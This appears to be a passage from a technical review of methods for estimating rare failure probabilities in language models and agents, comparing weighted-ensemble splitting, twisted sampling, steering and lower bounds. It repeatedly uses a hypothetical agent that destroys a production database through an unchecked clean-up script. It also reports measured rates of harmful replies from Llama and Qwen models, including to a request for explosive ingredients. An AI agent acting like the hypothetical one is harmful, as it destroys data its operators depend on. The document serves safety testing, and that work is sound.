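Suppose the disk-space tester trains a twist level by level. In the first round, a trajectory counts as a success if it lists the database directory or destroys the database. The tester runs the agent 10,000 times and gets about 100 successes. The agent should also write a clean-up script with an unchecked folder name in about 30 runs, but there is a 91% chance that none of those runs destroys anything. If none does, all the successes come from the visible route, and the training data contain about 30 examples of the dangerous script that look harmless.

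Training raises the twist for prefixes like the successes and lowers it for the others. Suppose this makes script failures ten times less likely in the next round. The new twist then learns from a sample with even fewer script failures, which makes the script look even safer. After three such rounds, the probability of a script failure has dropped from 0.000009 per run to 0.000000009.

The tester now makes a final estimate with 10,000 fresh runs. All but about one in 11,000 such estimates include no script failures and come out close to 0.000001 instead of the true 0.00001. In the remaining case, a single script failure has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.1. The estimate is still correct on average, so this is an extreme form of apparent bias.

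Repeating the estimate 20 times with the same twist would give 20 answers that agree closely, with only about a 0.2% chance of seeing a script failure. If the tester repeated the whole procedure 20 times, including the training, there would be an 83% chance that at least one of the first rounds contained a script failure. An error bar for a learned score should therefore come from separate training runs, which may take far more compute than the estimates.

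This loss would not occur with unlimited examples, because every real failure also counts as a success in the earlier rounds. But the script accounts for only 0.09% of the successes in the first round, compared with 90% at the end, so a small first sample will usually miss it.

This sequence of events is an argument. None of the papers above follows a known second route through several rounds of training, but some of their results support parts of the argument. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* trained twists for stories above a toxicity threshold of 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. The estimate was within 8% of the reference for the original event but 61% too low for the wider one, because the sampler had seldom produced the newly included stories. The paper proves that an ideal sampler for the original event would never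 produce them. A twist trained on examples from one route has a similar problem, because its training target is narrower than the event the tester cares about.

Yang and colleagues warn that training a sampler to produce an event more often can concentrate it on a few easily found trajectories. Their method tracks the effective sample size during training and keeps the model closer to the original when the sample weights become uneven. This guards against uneven weights among the failures the sampler has found, but it can't detect routes to failure that the sampler never finds. Xun and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work that judged samplers by their own output, which can leave out whatever the sampler rarely visits.

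The tester can limit the damage by keeping some of the runs unsteered. Xun and colleagues found that blending a trained sampler's next-token probabilities with the original model's greatly reduced the divergence from the target when that divergence was high. More simply, the tester can take a tenth of the final runs from the original agent and weight every run by its probability under that agent divided by its probability under the whole mixture. No weight can then exceed ten, so the variance is never more than about ten times that of naive Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. For the disk-space agent, a script failure would raise the estimate to about 0.001 instead of 0.1. Such a failure would appear in roughly one in 110 estimates, because only the thousand unsteered runs have a realistic chance of producing it.

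## Several scores compared on the same rare outputs

The experiments so far used different models, events and budgets, so they don't show which kind of score works best. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* comes closer to an answer because it keeps the task and budget fixed and changes only the score. Its sampler is a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other.

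### Bins, copies and weights

A weighted ensemble follows a fixed number of prefixes whose weights always add up to one. At regular checkpoints, the tester sorts the prefixes into bins by score and divides the places among the occupied bins. If a bin has fewer prefixes than places, the tester copies some of them. If it has more, the tester keeps a random selection, which is called merging. In both cases, the resulting prefixes share the bin's total weight equally.

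Suppose a tester starts eight prefixes with a weight of 0.125 each. At the first checkpoint, six score low and two score high, and each bin gets four places. At the second checkpoint, one of the high-scoring prefixes has moved into a new top bin.

| Checkpoint | Bin | Prefixes before | Total weight | Places | New weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 6 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | High | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.0625 |
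| 2 | Low | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | High | 3 | 0.1875 | 3 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | Top | 1 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.03125 |

If one of the two top prefixes then ends in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 0.03125. Eight independent runs could only have given zero or a multiple of 0.125.

Unlike ordinary splitting, a weighted ensemble keeps some prefixes from every occupied bin, including the lowest, and counts a failure wherever it happens. This means it has no exclusion bias, as long as the tester checks every final trajectory.

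The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. Take a prefix of weight w in a bin with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to that prefix with probability w/W, so it gets nw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so their total weight averages w, the prefix's original weight, whatever W and n are. Between checkpoints the unmodified model writes the text, which leaves the average of the value function V unchanged, as in ordinary splitting. The tester can use a different score at each checkpoint, as long as the bins depend only on what has happened so far.

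### What makes a set of bins good

The choice of bins does affect the variance, which the paper breaks down exactly:

Variance = Σ E[ Σ w² U ] + Σ E[ Σ (W²/n) D ]

The outer sums run over the checkpoints, and E is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure. The first inner sum runs over prefixes. U measures how much a prefix's chance of failure could change by the next checkpoint, so this term measures the randomness from continuing the text. The second inner sum runs over bins. D is the variance of V among the prefixes in a bin, so this term measures the randomness from choosing which of them to keep. If all the prefixes in a bin have the same chance of failure, D is zero and it doesn't matter which ones the tester keeps.

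Both terms grow with the square of the weights, so a dangerous prefix adds the most error when it falls in a heavy bin with few places. Suppose the disk-space tester follows 1,000 prefixes in seven bins. The lowest bin has about 90% of the weight and 143 places. It contains the prefixes in which the agent has written, but not yet run, a clean-up script with an unchecked folder name. Such prefixes make up 0.3% of all trajectories, and 0.3% of these will destroy the database. The relative error from this route is about 2,400%, compared with about 1,000% for naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 runs. If these prefixes had their own bin with 125 places, the error would fall to about 150%.

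The tester would not have to know that the scripts were dangerous. Ordinary splitting needs a score that ranks prefixes, because it discards the lowest-scoring ones. A weighted ensemble with the same number of places in each bin only needs a score that separates prefixes with different chances of failure, and the bins can be in any order. Clusters of similar prefixes can therefore be used as a score, even if nobody knows which cluster is closest to failure.

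Adding bins does not always help, because each bin then gets fewer places. Under equal allocation, doubling the number of bins at a checkpoint lowers that checkpoint's contribution to the variance only if it cuts the sum of W²(U + D), with U averaged over each bin, by more than half.

### Toxic stories with different scores

In the main test, TinyStories-33M, the story model from the twist experiments, adds 20 tokens to a fixed opening. A story counts as a failure if a toxicity classifier scores it above a threshold. For one opening, a direct sample of 1,048,576 stories contained 13 failures, which gives a reference probability of 0.0000124.

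Each method had a budget of 14,336 stories per run, and the researchers report 40 runs with different random seeds. (The shares of weighted-ensemble runs that returned zero are all multiples of 1/34, so the table may cover only 34 of the 40.) The weighted ensemble sorted its prefixes into bins every four tokens. One version assigned them at random, another used the toxicity classifier throughout, and the others used the story model's activations for the first eight tokens and the classifier after that.

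The researchers turned activations into bins by averaging one layer's activations over the tokens written so far, reducing the result to 32 numbers and grouping similar prefixes into 12 clusters. This involves no training on failures. The comparison also included twisted sampling and the method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which adds a vector to a model's activations to make harmful text more likely and corrects for this with weights. Both of these methods used 10,240 of their stories for training.

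In the next table, the estimates and spreads are in units of 10⁻⁵, so the reference is 1.24. The spread is the standard deviation between runs. Efficiency, calculated from the spread, is the number of naive samples that one sample from the method is equivalent to.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread | Runs returning zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
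| Classifier alone | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Final-layer activations, then classifier | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Third- and final-layer activations, then classifier | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Third-layer activations, then classifier | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Twisted sampling | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Steered model | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |

The paper doesn't give efficiencies for the last two methods, but they can be calculated with the same formula. Naive Monte Carlo with 14,336 stories would have a spread of 2.94 and return zero in about 84% of runs. Random bins did worse because they copy prefixes regardless of how likely each is to lead to a failure, so the few failures occur in clusters.

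With the classifier alone as the score, 97% of the final stories were failures, more than with any other score. With the final-layer activations, only 77% were failures, but the estimates were more than five times as efficient. A sampler can fill its population with failures by copying a few early prefixes many times, so the share of failures in the final population is a poor guide to how common failures are.

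Even with the best score, the spread between seeds was 1.6 times the probability itself, so a single run shows only roughly how rare the event is. Averaging 40 runs reduces the standard error to about 25% but takes more than half a million stories. The reference is also uncertain by about 28%, because it is based on 13 failures. The average estimates for the three activation scores are within 5% of the reference, which is much closer than expected given these errors. The researchers also selected these three scores from 32 versions they tried, which differed in layer, method of combining tokens and switching time.

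### Low estimates that look efficient

The researchers ran the same test on three other openings. The next table compares the classifier alone with the final-layer activations. The switch always came after eight tokens. Probabilities are again in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Opening | Reference | Classifier alone | Its efficiency | Activations, then classifier | Its efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.19 | 0.27 | 23.6 | 1.97 | 2.48 |
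| 2 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 0.38 | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 4.39 | 4.41 | 0.66 | 4.23 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 9.06 | 5.23 | 1.80 | 6.25 | 0.64 |

On the first opening, the classifier alone appears to be almost 24 times as efficient as naive sampling, but its average estimate is 88% below the reference, or 15 of its own standard errors. Efficiency is calculated from the spread between runs, which is small here because nearly all the runs missed the same failures. The classifier appears more efficient than naive sampling only on the first and fourth openings, the two where its average estimate is clearly too low.

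The estimator is unbiased, so this is apparent bias. Reaching the true average depends on a few very large estimates, which didn't occur in 40 runs. On the first opening, 21 of the 32 activation scores had averages below the reference. Some of the others had averages far above it and very large spreads, such as 6.78 with a spread of 26.7. The average over all 32 scores, about 1,280 runs in total, is 1.84, which agrees with the reference of 2.19 within its error of about 21%.

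The fourth opening shows the risk of choosing a score after seeing the results. The paper's main comparison for that opening uses final-layer activations with a switch after 12 tokens, which had an efficiency of 5.6. The version that did well on the second opening, with a switch after eight tokens, had an efficiency of only 0.64 on the fourth. A tester who doesn't know the true probability can't choose between the versions by comparing their estimates with it.

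The variance formula can mislead in the same way when a tester estimates its terms from a run's own data. The researchers estimated each checkpoint's contribution to the variance from which prefixes later produced failures. The estimates were lower for the activation scores than for the classifier alone at most checkpoints, as expected. For random bins, they were zero at every checkpoint because those runs produced almost no failures, and the paper cautions against reading this as low variance.

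Settings other than the score also made a large difference. On the first opening, the average estimate using final-layer activations was off by 10% with 12 bins, 36% with four and 91% with 16. Sixteen bins may leave too few prefixes in each bin. But the theory gives no reason to expect such a sharp change, and these settings might rank differently in another set of 40 runs.

### A classifier that responds too late

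Choosing a progress score is separate from defining failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the quantity that defines the rare event from the one that steers the sampling, which can be a proxy that is easier to compute. Its experiments, on events such as a story model writing text that is very hard to read, use the same quantity for both. This suits the paper's sampler, which rewrites the end of a text and then accepts or rejects the complete new version, whereas a weighted ensemble has to score unfinished texts.

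A toxicity classifier measures how toxic a text is so far. After four or eight tokens, a story that will turn toxic may contain nothing toxic yet, so it gets about the same score as a harmless one. The paper follows two prefixes from the first opening, for which a score of 7 or more counts as failure.

| Tokens written | Story that became a failure | Story that stayed below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
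| 12 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 6.33 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 9.29 | 1.53 |

At 12 tokens, the classifier scored the wrong story higher. Four tokens earlier, the story that became a failure had scored −4.13, deep in the harmless range. A sampler that relied on the classifier would have had little reason to copy it before the last checkpoint. (The finished story is about a donkey that puts its head out of a hole and kicks it, so the classifier was probably wrong to call it toxic at all.)

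Activations may contain more information early in the output because the model uses them to choose what comes next. Two openings can be equally polite while the model's activations already reflect different subjects, moods or directions. The paper cites earlier studies that used a model's activations on the first few tokens to predict whether its reply would be safe. The researchers switch to the classifier partway through the output because it then has more text to assess, and it measures the event directly.

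However, clustering groups prefixes by whatever differs most between them, which may be grammar or the main character's name, and uses no information about failure. None of the 32 versions was best on every opening, but averaging the final layer over all tokens was fairly reliable.

All these scores were for short texts and are harder to apply to a tool-using agent. An average over eight tokens still reflects each token, but an agent's prefix may run to thousands of tokens, so one line with an unchecked folder name would barely change the average. A tester would probably have to cluster the activations from the latest action separately, which the paper doesn't test.

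### Harmful requests to larger models

The second test measures how often Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful reply to a fixed request. The researchers chose one request from each of six categories in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and graded the replies with the benchmark's judge. Each method used 1,024 samples and five seeds. The weighted ensemble sorted the prefixes every 16 tokens and switched from final-layer activations to the judge after 96 of the 256 tokens. The reference probabilities come from 10,000 direct samples.

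The table gives harmful replies per 1,000 and the spread between seeds. The last column shows the spread expected from naive Monte Carlo with 1,024 samples, calculated from the reference.

| Category | Reference | Twisted sampling | Steered model | Judge alone | Activations, then judge | Naive spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 25.9 | 11.8 ± 5.4 | 17.9 ± 6.3 | 17.7 ± 4.1 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 5.0 |
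| Hate or harassment | 37.9 | 7.9 ± 4.2 | 21.3 ± 7.2 | 20.6 ± 11.8 | 31.9 ± 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Illegal goods | 2.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5.7 ± 1.3 | 4.0 ± 1.5 | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Non-violent crime | 8.3 | 1.7 ± 1.4 | 4.4 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 1.5 | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Sexual content | 12.4 | 6.8 ± 2.7 | 8.3 ± 2.1 | 15.3 ± 15.2 | 13.2 ± 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Violence | 4.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 9.9 ± 2.6 | 7.1 ± 1.6 | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 2.0 |

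Activations followed by the judge gave the closest average in every row, and in all six categories on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. The paper doesn't compare the methods with naive Monte Carlo on the same budget, and the last column suggests a less clear advantage over it. The spread with activations was larger than naive Monte Carlo's in three categories and smaller in the other three. These events were also common enough that 1,024 ordinary replies included between three and 39 harmful ones on average.

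On the illegal-goods request, twisted sampling estimated zero with all five seeds, so ranking the methods by agreement between seeds would have put it first. It used 768 of its 1,024 samples to train the twists, leaving 256 for each estimate. If those 256 replies had come from the unmodified model, all five estimates would have been zero only about 4% of the time, so the twists probably steered the sampler away from the harmful replies.

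On Qwen2.5-7B, twisted sampling gave an average estimate of about 3 × 10⁻²⁹ for the violence category, compared with a reference of 0.0017. About 0.3% of its samples were harmful replies, but the original model would almost never write them, so their weights were close to zero. The samples did not include the harmful replies that made up the real probability.

The weighted ensemble's small spreads may also be unreliable. On the illegal-goods request, the failures in a typical run with activations carried as much information as about 1.6 independent failures. Estimates based on so little information should vary by far more than the reported 22%, and five seeds are too few to measure a spread reliably.

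The comparison may be unfair to the steered model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* chose the steering once in its own experiments, using a tenth of the benchmark's requests, and then drew 1,000 samples for each request. Here the steered model had only 256 samples per estimate after tuning.

### When only an API is available

Companies that offer a model through an API, an interface for sending it text and receiving replies, usually don't reveal its activations. A weighted ensemble can still run without them because, like plain splitting, it only has to continue saved prefixes.

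The simplest remaining score is the judge or classifier used throughout. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates with the judge alone were between 23% and 65% away from the reference, compared with 7% to 26% when activations came first. Part of the reason may be that the judge has only five possible scores. If nearly all early prefixes get a zero, they share one bin and the sampler has no basis for choosing among them.

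The paper also suggests, but doesn't test, passing each prefix through a separate text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and clustering the results. The embedding model would process only what the tested model has written, so it would miss any intention that is present in the activations but not yet in the text. The bins might still be better than the zeros a judge gives to early prefixes, since they would at least separate prefixes about different things.

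### Changing the definition of failure afterwards

A company may decide after a test that its definition of failure was too narrow. With a weighted ensemble, the tester can check the saved trajectories against the new definition and add up the weights of those that now count as failures. The new estimate is also unbiased, because the unmodified model generated every trajectory and the proof of unbiasedness holds for any bins, including ones designed for a different event.

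A sampler that steers the model towards the old event may hardly ever produce the newly included outputs. Let ρ be the share of the wider event's probability that is new, and let η be the chance that the old sampler produces a new case. With N independent samples, the squared relative error of the reused estimate is at least

(ρ²/η − 1) / N

If 85% of the wider event is new and the old sampler produces a new case once in 10,000 samples, an estimate from 4,096 samples has a relative error of at least 130%. The steered method can mix in some of the original model's probabilities, which keeps η above zero but may leave it very small.

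The researchers tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling. On the third opening, the steered model's estimate was 58% too low at the lowest threshold, close to the 61% already reported for twisted sampling. The weighted ensemble's estimate was within 4% at every threshold when it used final-layer activations, but 14% too high at the lowest threshold when it used the classifier alone.

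The result for the first opening is less favorable to the classifier. The table shows the classifier's estimates from the same saved stories at each threshold, in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Threshold | Reference | Classifier alone | Activations, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (original) | 2.19 | 0.27 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 3.62 | 0.41 | 2.64 |
| 5 | 4.96 | 1.07 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 8.77 | 3.53 | 8.80 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 16.9 |

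At a threshold of 3, the classifier alone has an error of less than 1%, but on the rarer event the same runs give an estimate that is too low by a factor of eight. Glasserman and colleagues saw the same pattern in their queues, where the estimate was accurate at a short target length and very poor at a long one.

Lowering a threshold adds milder cases of the same behaviour, which probably develop much as the severe ones do. A new kind of failure would be a harder test. Suppose the disk-space tester later decides that leaking customer data also counts as a failure. The saved trajectories still have the right weights, but most of the copies went to prefixes that were approaching the database. If leaks happen mainly in the lowest bin, which has only 143 of the 1,000 trajectories, the new estimate would be noisier than one from 1,000 ordinary runs.

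## Checking whether a score has missed a route

A tester who doesn't know the true failure probability can't tell directly whether a score has missed a route. The table compares the scores described so far by the source of their information about failure and the kind of error a missed route causes.

| Type of score | Who supplies the knowledge of failure | What it can miss | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
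| Hand-written levels, such as the six disk-space rules | The tester | Routes the tester didn't think of | Exclusion bias if a failure must cross every level, apparent bias if every failure counts |
| A simple measurement, such as queue length or position | The tester, by choosing what to measure | A route that starts by moving in another direction | Apparent bias |
| Required milestones | The author of the task | Completions that skip or reorder a step | Exclusion bias |
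| Language-model judge | The judge's training and its rubric | Failures with no early sign in the text | Apparent bias, or exclusion bias if the judge also decides what counts as failure and overlooks some |
| Twist function | Sampled failures, or a graded score for finished texts | Routes missing from the training examples | Apparent bias, repeated in every estimate that uses the same twist |
| Distance from known failures | Whoever labelled the failures | Kinds of failure that nobody has labelled | Exclusion bias |
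| Clusters of activations | Nobody, since the clusters ignore failure | Dangerous prefixes that resemble harmless ones | Apparent bias |

Checking every trajectory for the failure leaves only apparent bias, which is harder to deal with. There are several ways to look for it.

### Repeating the estimate

Close agreement between repetitions of the whole procedure is only weak evidence that the score hasn't missed a route. In the disk-space example, the probability that all 20 repetitions miss the script route is about 0.83.

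Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, measured how closely repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. They estimated how often a small language model, given a random input, ranks a particular token as the most likely next one. They used adaptive splitting on the model's activations instead of its text. The method starts with 2,000 recorded activation vectors and scores each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival. After each round of copying, it moves the copies in small random steps, accepting or rejecting each step based on a probability distribution fitted to recorded activations.

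When the method was run five times on each of 264 targets with reference probabilities, the standard deviation between runs on the same target was typically a factor of 1.3 or less. The errors varied far more from one token to another, with standard deviations ranging from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance of the log errors.

Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution rather than the score. On the hardest set of inputs, fitting a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of the 12 tokens tested, while fitting a distribution with much heavier tails produced no underestimates that large. The usual diagnostics didn't reveal the problem, because the sampler accepted about the intended share of moves even in runs whose final estimates were far too low.

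### Comparing different scores

Adaptive splitting is unbiased with any score, so two scores should give the same average after enough runs. Bréhier and colleagues recommend using this as a test. The tester estimates the probability with several scores, and varies the number of trajectories and how many each step replaces. If the confidence intervals don't overlap, the tester adds runs until they do.

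This check would have worked on one of the story openings in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The average with the activation score was seven times the average with the classifier alone, so a tester would have known something was wrong even without a reference value.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because two scores can neglect the same route. In the two-channel problem, closeness to the right valley and horizontal position both neglect the upper channel, and their averages depend on a few huge estimates. For these two scores, the next table leaves out the largest 1,000 of six million estimates. A tester who did 1,000 runs would have about an 85% chance of seeing none of the omitted estimates. The values are in units of 10⁻¹¹, and a higher β means a rarer event.

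| β | Distance from start, all runs | Closeness to target, without the largest 1,000 | Horizontal position, without the largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.67 | 170 | 42 | 48 |
| 9.33 | 32 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.91 | 1.0 |

The estimates in the last two columns differ by less than 15%, but both are between 3.5 and 7 times too low, so their agreement would have falsely reassured a tester who compared only those two scores.

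Statisticians have the same problem with the marginal likelihood, the total probability that a model assigns to a set of data. Like a failure probability, it is a sum over too many possibilities to list. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, note that researchers often judge estimators by whether their results agree. They credit Iain Murray with the observation that seemingly very different methods can give nearly the same value with high confidence and all be far from the truth.

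The scores should therefore come from different ideas about how the failure happens. For the disk-space agent, asking a judge whether the agent is getting closer to the database directory adds little to the six hand-written levels. A score for how much data the agent's scripts could delete in the worst case would be a better comparison, because it would rise when the agent writes a script with an unchecked folder name. If the scores disagree, the tester shouldn't pick the one with the smallest spread. An equally weighted average is still unbiased if the tester decides on it beforehand.

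Grosse and colleagues test an estimator on simulated data, where they can bound the right answer from both sides. They say this gives only a rough indication of how it will do on real data. A tester could do something similar by planting a failure. A colleague who hasn't seen the score could pick an action that the agent takes once in 1,000 trajectories, and make the sandbox destroy a dummy database one time in 100 when the agent takes that action. The estimate should then rise by 0.00001, and if it doesn't, the score has missed the planted route. None of these papers tries this on an agent, and a score that catches one planted route may still miss a real one.

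### Counting the ancestors of the failures

Splitting may produce a hundred failures that all descend from one or two early prefixes. The tester can check for this by numbering the survivors of the first stage, giving each copy its parent's number, and counting how many different numbers appear among the final failures.

Some loss of ancestors is normal. With six levels, a one-in-ten chance of passing each level, and 1,000 trajectories per stage, about 100 prefixes survive the first stage. Even if all of them are equally likely to lead to failure, each has about a 71% chance of losing all its descendants over the next five stages. The final failures should therefore descend from about 29 early prefixes. If they descend from only two or three, the estimate depends on a few chance events early in the run, and the usual error formula greatly understates the error.

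The tester should also check how evenly the failures divide among the ancestors. If a script failure occurs in the first stage of a disk-space run, nearly all the final trajectories may be copies of it, even though a few others still come from different ancestors.

A healthy ancestor count doesn't show that the score covers every route. A disk-space run that misses the script would also have about 29 ancestors, all on the visible route.

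The tester can learn more by recording which route each failure took and comparing the runs. In the two-channel problem, runs with 100 trajectories rarely used both channels, but Bréhier and colleagues note that a single run with a larger population does use both. If different runs find different routes, the population is too small to keep all the known routes in one run, and it may be losing others that no run has found.

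This also matters for their advice to do many small runs instead of a few large ones. Small runs finish sooner on parallel machines, and in an idealised case they give the same variance for the same total number of trajectories. But Rolland and Simonnet found that with a poor score, near the temperature at which one route takes over from another, the variance peaks and convergence can be much slower than usual. A tester who uses small runs should therefore also do some large ones to see whether new routes appear.

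### Running the agent without a score

Ordinary runs don't depend on a score, so a route the score misses can't bias an estimate made from them. If p is the probability of failure by any route, including routes nobody has thought of, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

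*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version of this limit, which is about 3.7/n at the same confidence.

| Ordinary runs without a failure | 95% upper limit | Cost at ten cents per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | $100 |
| 20,000 | 0.00015 | $2,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | $100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | $300,000 |

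The first stage of splitting already includes some of these runs, because it starts from the unmodified agent and lets every trajectory that doesn't cross the first level run to the end. If the disk-space tester repeats the procedure 20 times and checks every trajectory, the first stages contain 20,000 trajectories. If none of them fails without crossing a level, the probability of such failures is below 0.00015. That is still 150 times the estimate of 0.000001 that splitting would typically produce.

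Ordinary runs are more useful for finding the actions that make a failure possible, which are often much more common than the failure itself. The disk-space agent writes a script with an unchecked folder name in three trajectories out of 1,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Somebody who reads the low-scoring trajectories and recognises the danger can add a rule for such scripts to the score, even if no run has lost the database.

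### A limit from below but not from above

A high estimate is better evidence than a low one. As with the twisted sampler, Markov's inequality implies that an unbiased estimate that is never negative is at least 20 times the true probability no more than 5% of the time. If this happened more often, the average estimate would exceed the true probability. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least one twentieth of the estimate.

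*Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) states the same limit in logarithms. The chance that the log of such an estimate exceeds the log of the true value by b or more is at most e⁻ᵇ. The paper adds that combining several samples can strengthen the bound.

One way to combine independent estimates is to take the smallest. The probability that all 20 estimates are at least *a* times the true value is at most (1/*a*)²⁰, which is 5% when *a* is 1.16. In the disk-space example, the smallest of 20 estimates would typically be around 0.0000006. Dividing by 1.16 gives a lower limit of about 0.0000005, compared with 0.00000005 from a single estimate of 0.000001.

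This limit still holds under exclusion bias, because that bias only lowers the average of the estimates. Errors that raise the average invalidate it. These include a judge's false alarms, prepared states that are more dangerous than the agent's own, and copies that continue under different instructions.

This doesn't give a matching upper limit, because an unbiased estimate can be far too low almost every time. Suppose the agent can also fail by another route, which has probability 0.001 and never crosses a level. More than a third of splitting runs with 1,000 first-stage trajectories would contain no failure by that route, and their results would look the same as if the route didn't exist. An estimate of 0.000001 is therefore compatible with a true probability a thousand times higher. The tester needs ordinary runs to rule out such routes.

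### Adding up the harmful outputs

If a language model's token probabilities are available, a tester can calculate a lower limit on the probability of harm with no statistical uncertainty. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the tester can find some harmful replies and add up their probabilities. The true probability of harm can't be less than this sum.

Nazeri and colleagues search for such replies in a tree whose branches are possible next tokens. They compare the average activations of 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to find a direction associated with harm. The search then extends the prefix that best combines high probability with activations pointing in that direction. Once a prefix is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search adds the prefix's whole probability to the total. The direction acts as a progress score, and a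 bad one slows the search but can't make the resulting lower limit wrong.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 0.0000004. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of 0.052. The search does not reduce this upper limit, which is more than 100,000 times the lower one.

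The lower limit can also be far below the true probability if the model can express the same harmful content in many ways. Suppose a failure has a total probability of one in a million, spread evenly over a billion wordings. Finding 1,000 of them proves only that the probability is at least one in a trillion. For a tool-using agent, the tester would also need the probability of every observation, which a real server doesn't provide.

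*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) calculates an exact value for a pruned version of the tree. The pruning rule comes from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), who observed that models usually choose among only a few tokens at each step. The rule keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, up to a maximum number of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues treat everything the rule removes as unknown.

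This method distinguished between four models that gave no harmful replies to 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely token. Their calculated probability of harm ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The calculated values had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 with how often sampled replies were harmful.

For rare failures, however, the unknown part is far too large. Over eight tokens, a 99% threshold at each step guarantees only that the tree holds at least 92% of the probability, which leaves up to 8% unknown. Over 1,000 tokens, it would guarantee only 0.004%. Even this guarantee disappears if the limit on the number of tokens kept per step takes effect before the threshold is reached, and the search experiments kept at most two.

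Pruning also removes unlikely tokens that lead to failure. Nazeri and colleagues found a low-probability token that was consistently among the model's ten most likely choices, and the model gave harmful replies after writing it. A tree with two branches per step would probably leave that token out, and would then miss that route to failure even if the tester calculated everything else exactly.

### Choosing how to penalise underestimates

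When researchers know the true probabilities, they can compare estimators directly, but the ranking depends on how they measure error. Average squared error gives almost no weight to the rarest events. Measures based on logarithms or ratios treat rare and common events alike, but they are undefined when an estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss to deal with both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

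B = the integral from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high, and above 1.5 it is larger for the underestimate. Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by q^(α−2) to make rare and common events comparable. The table gives the results when ε is negligible.

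| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 | 40.5 |
| Ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| Twenty times too high | 5.39 | 2.05 | 0.45 |

At α = 1.5, an estimator that is always ten times too low performs better than one that is always twenty times too high, but at α = 2 it performs worse.

The same reversal happened in their experiments. They compared activation-space splitting with quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). QLD recombines parts of recorded activations as if they were independent, and it tends to overestimate probabilities. The tests covered 256 target tokens and eight kinds of input, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The next table gives the average losses, where lower is better.

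| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting was usually closer to the truth, but a few of its estimates were extremely low, and these dominate the average at α = 2. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. Its lead at α = 1.5 is somewhat uncertain because the reference probabilities for the rarest tokens are based on about four occurrences each. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable references, splitting no longer performed best on every model. All the events were single tokens from models with one to four layers, so the results may not apply to agents.

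Two other methods, which searched for inputs that trigger the token, often returned an estimate of zero. The loss can still be used to compare them with the rest, but the penalty for a zero depends heavily on ε. With the ε used at α = 1.5, the loss for a zero is about 1,100 when the true probability is one in a million.

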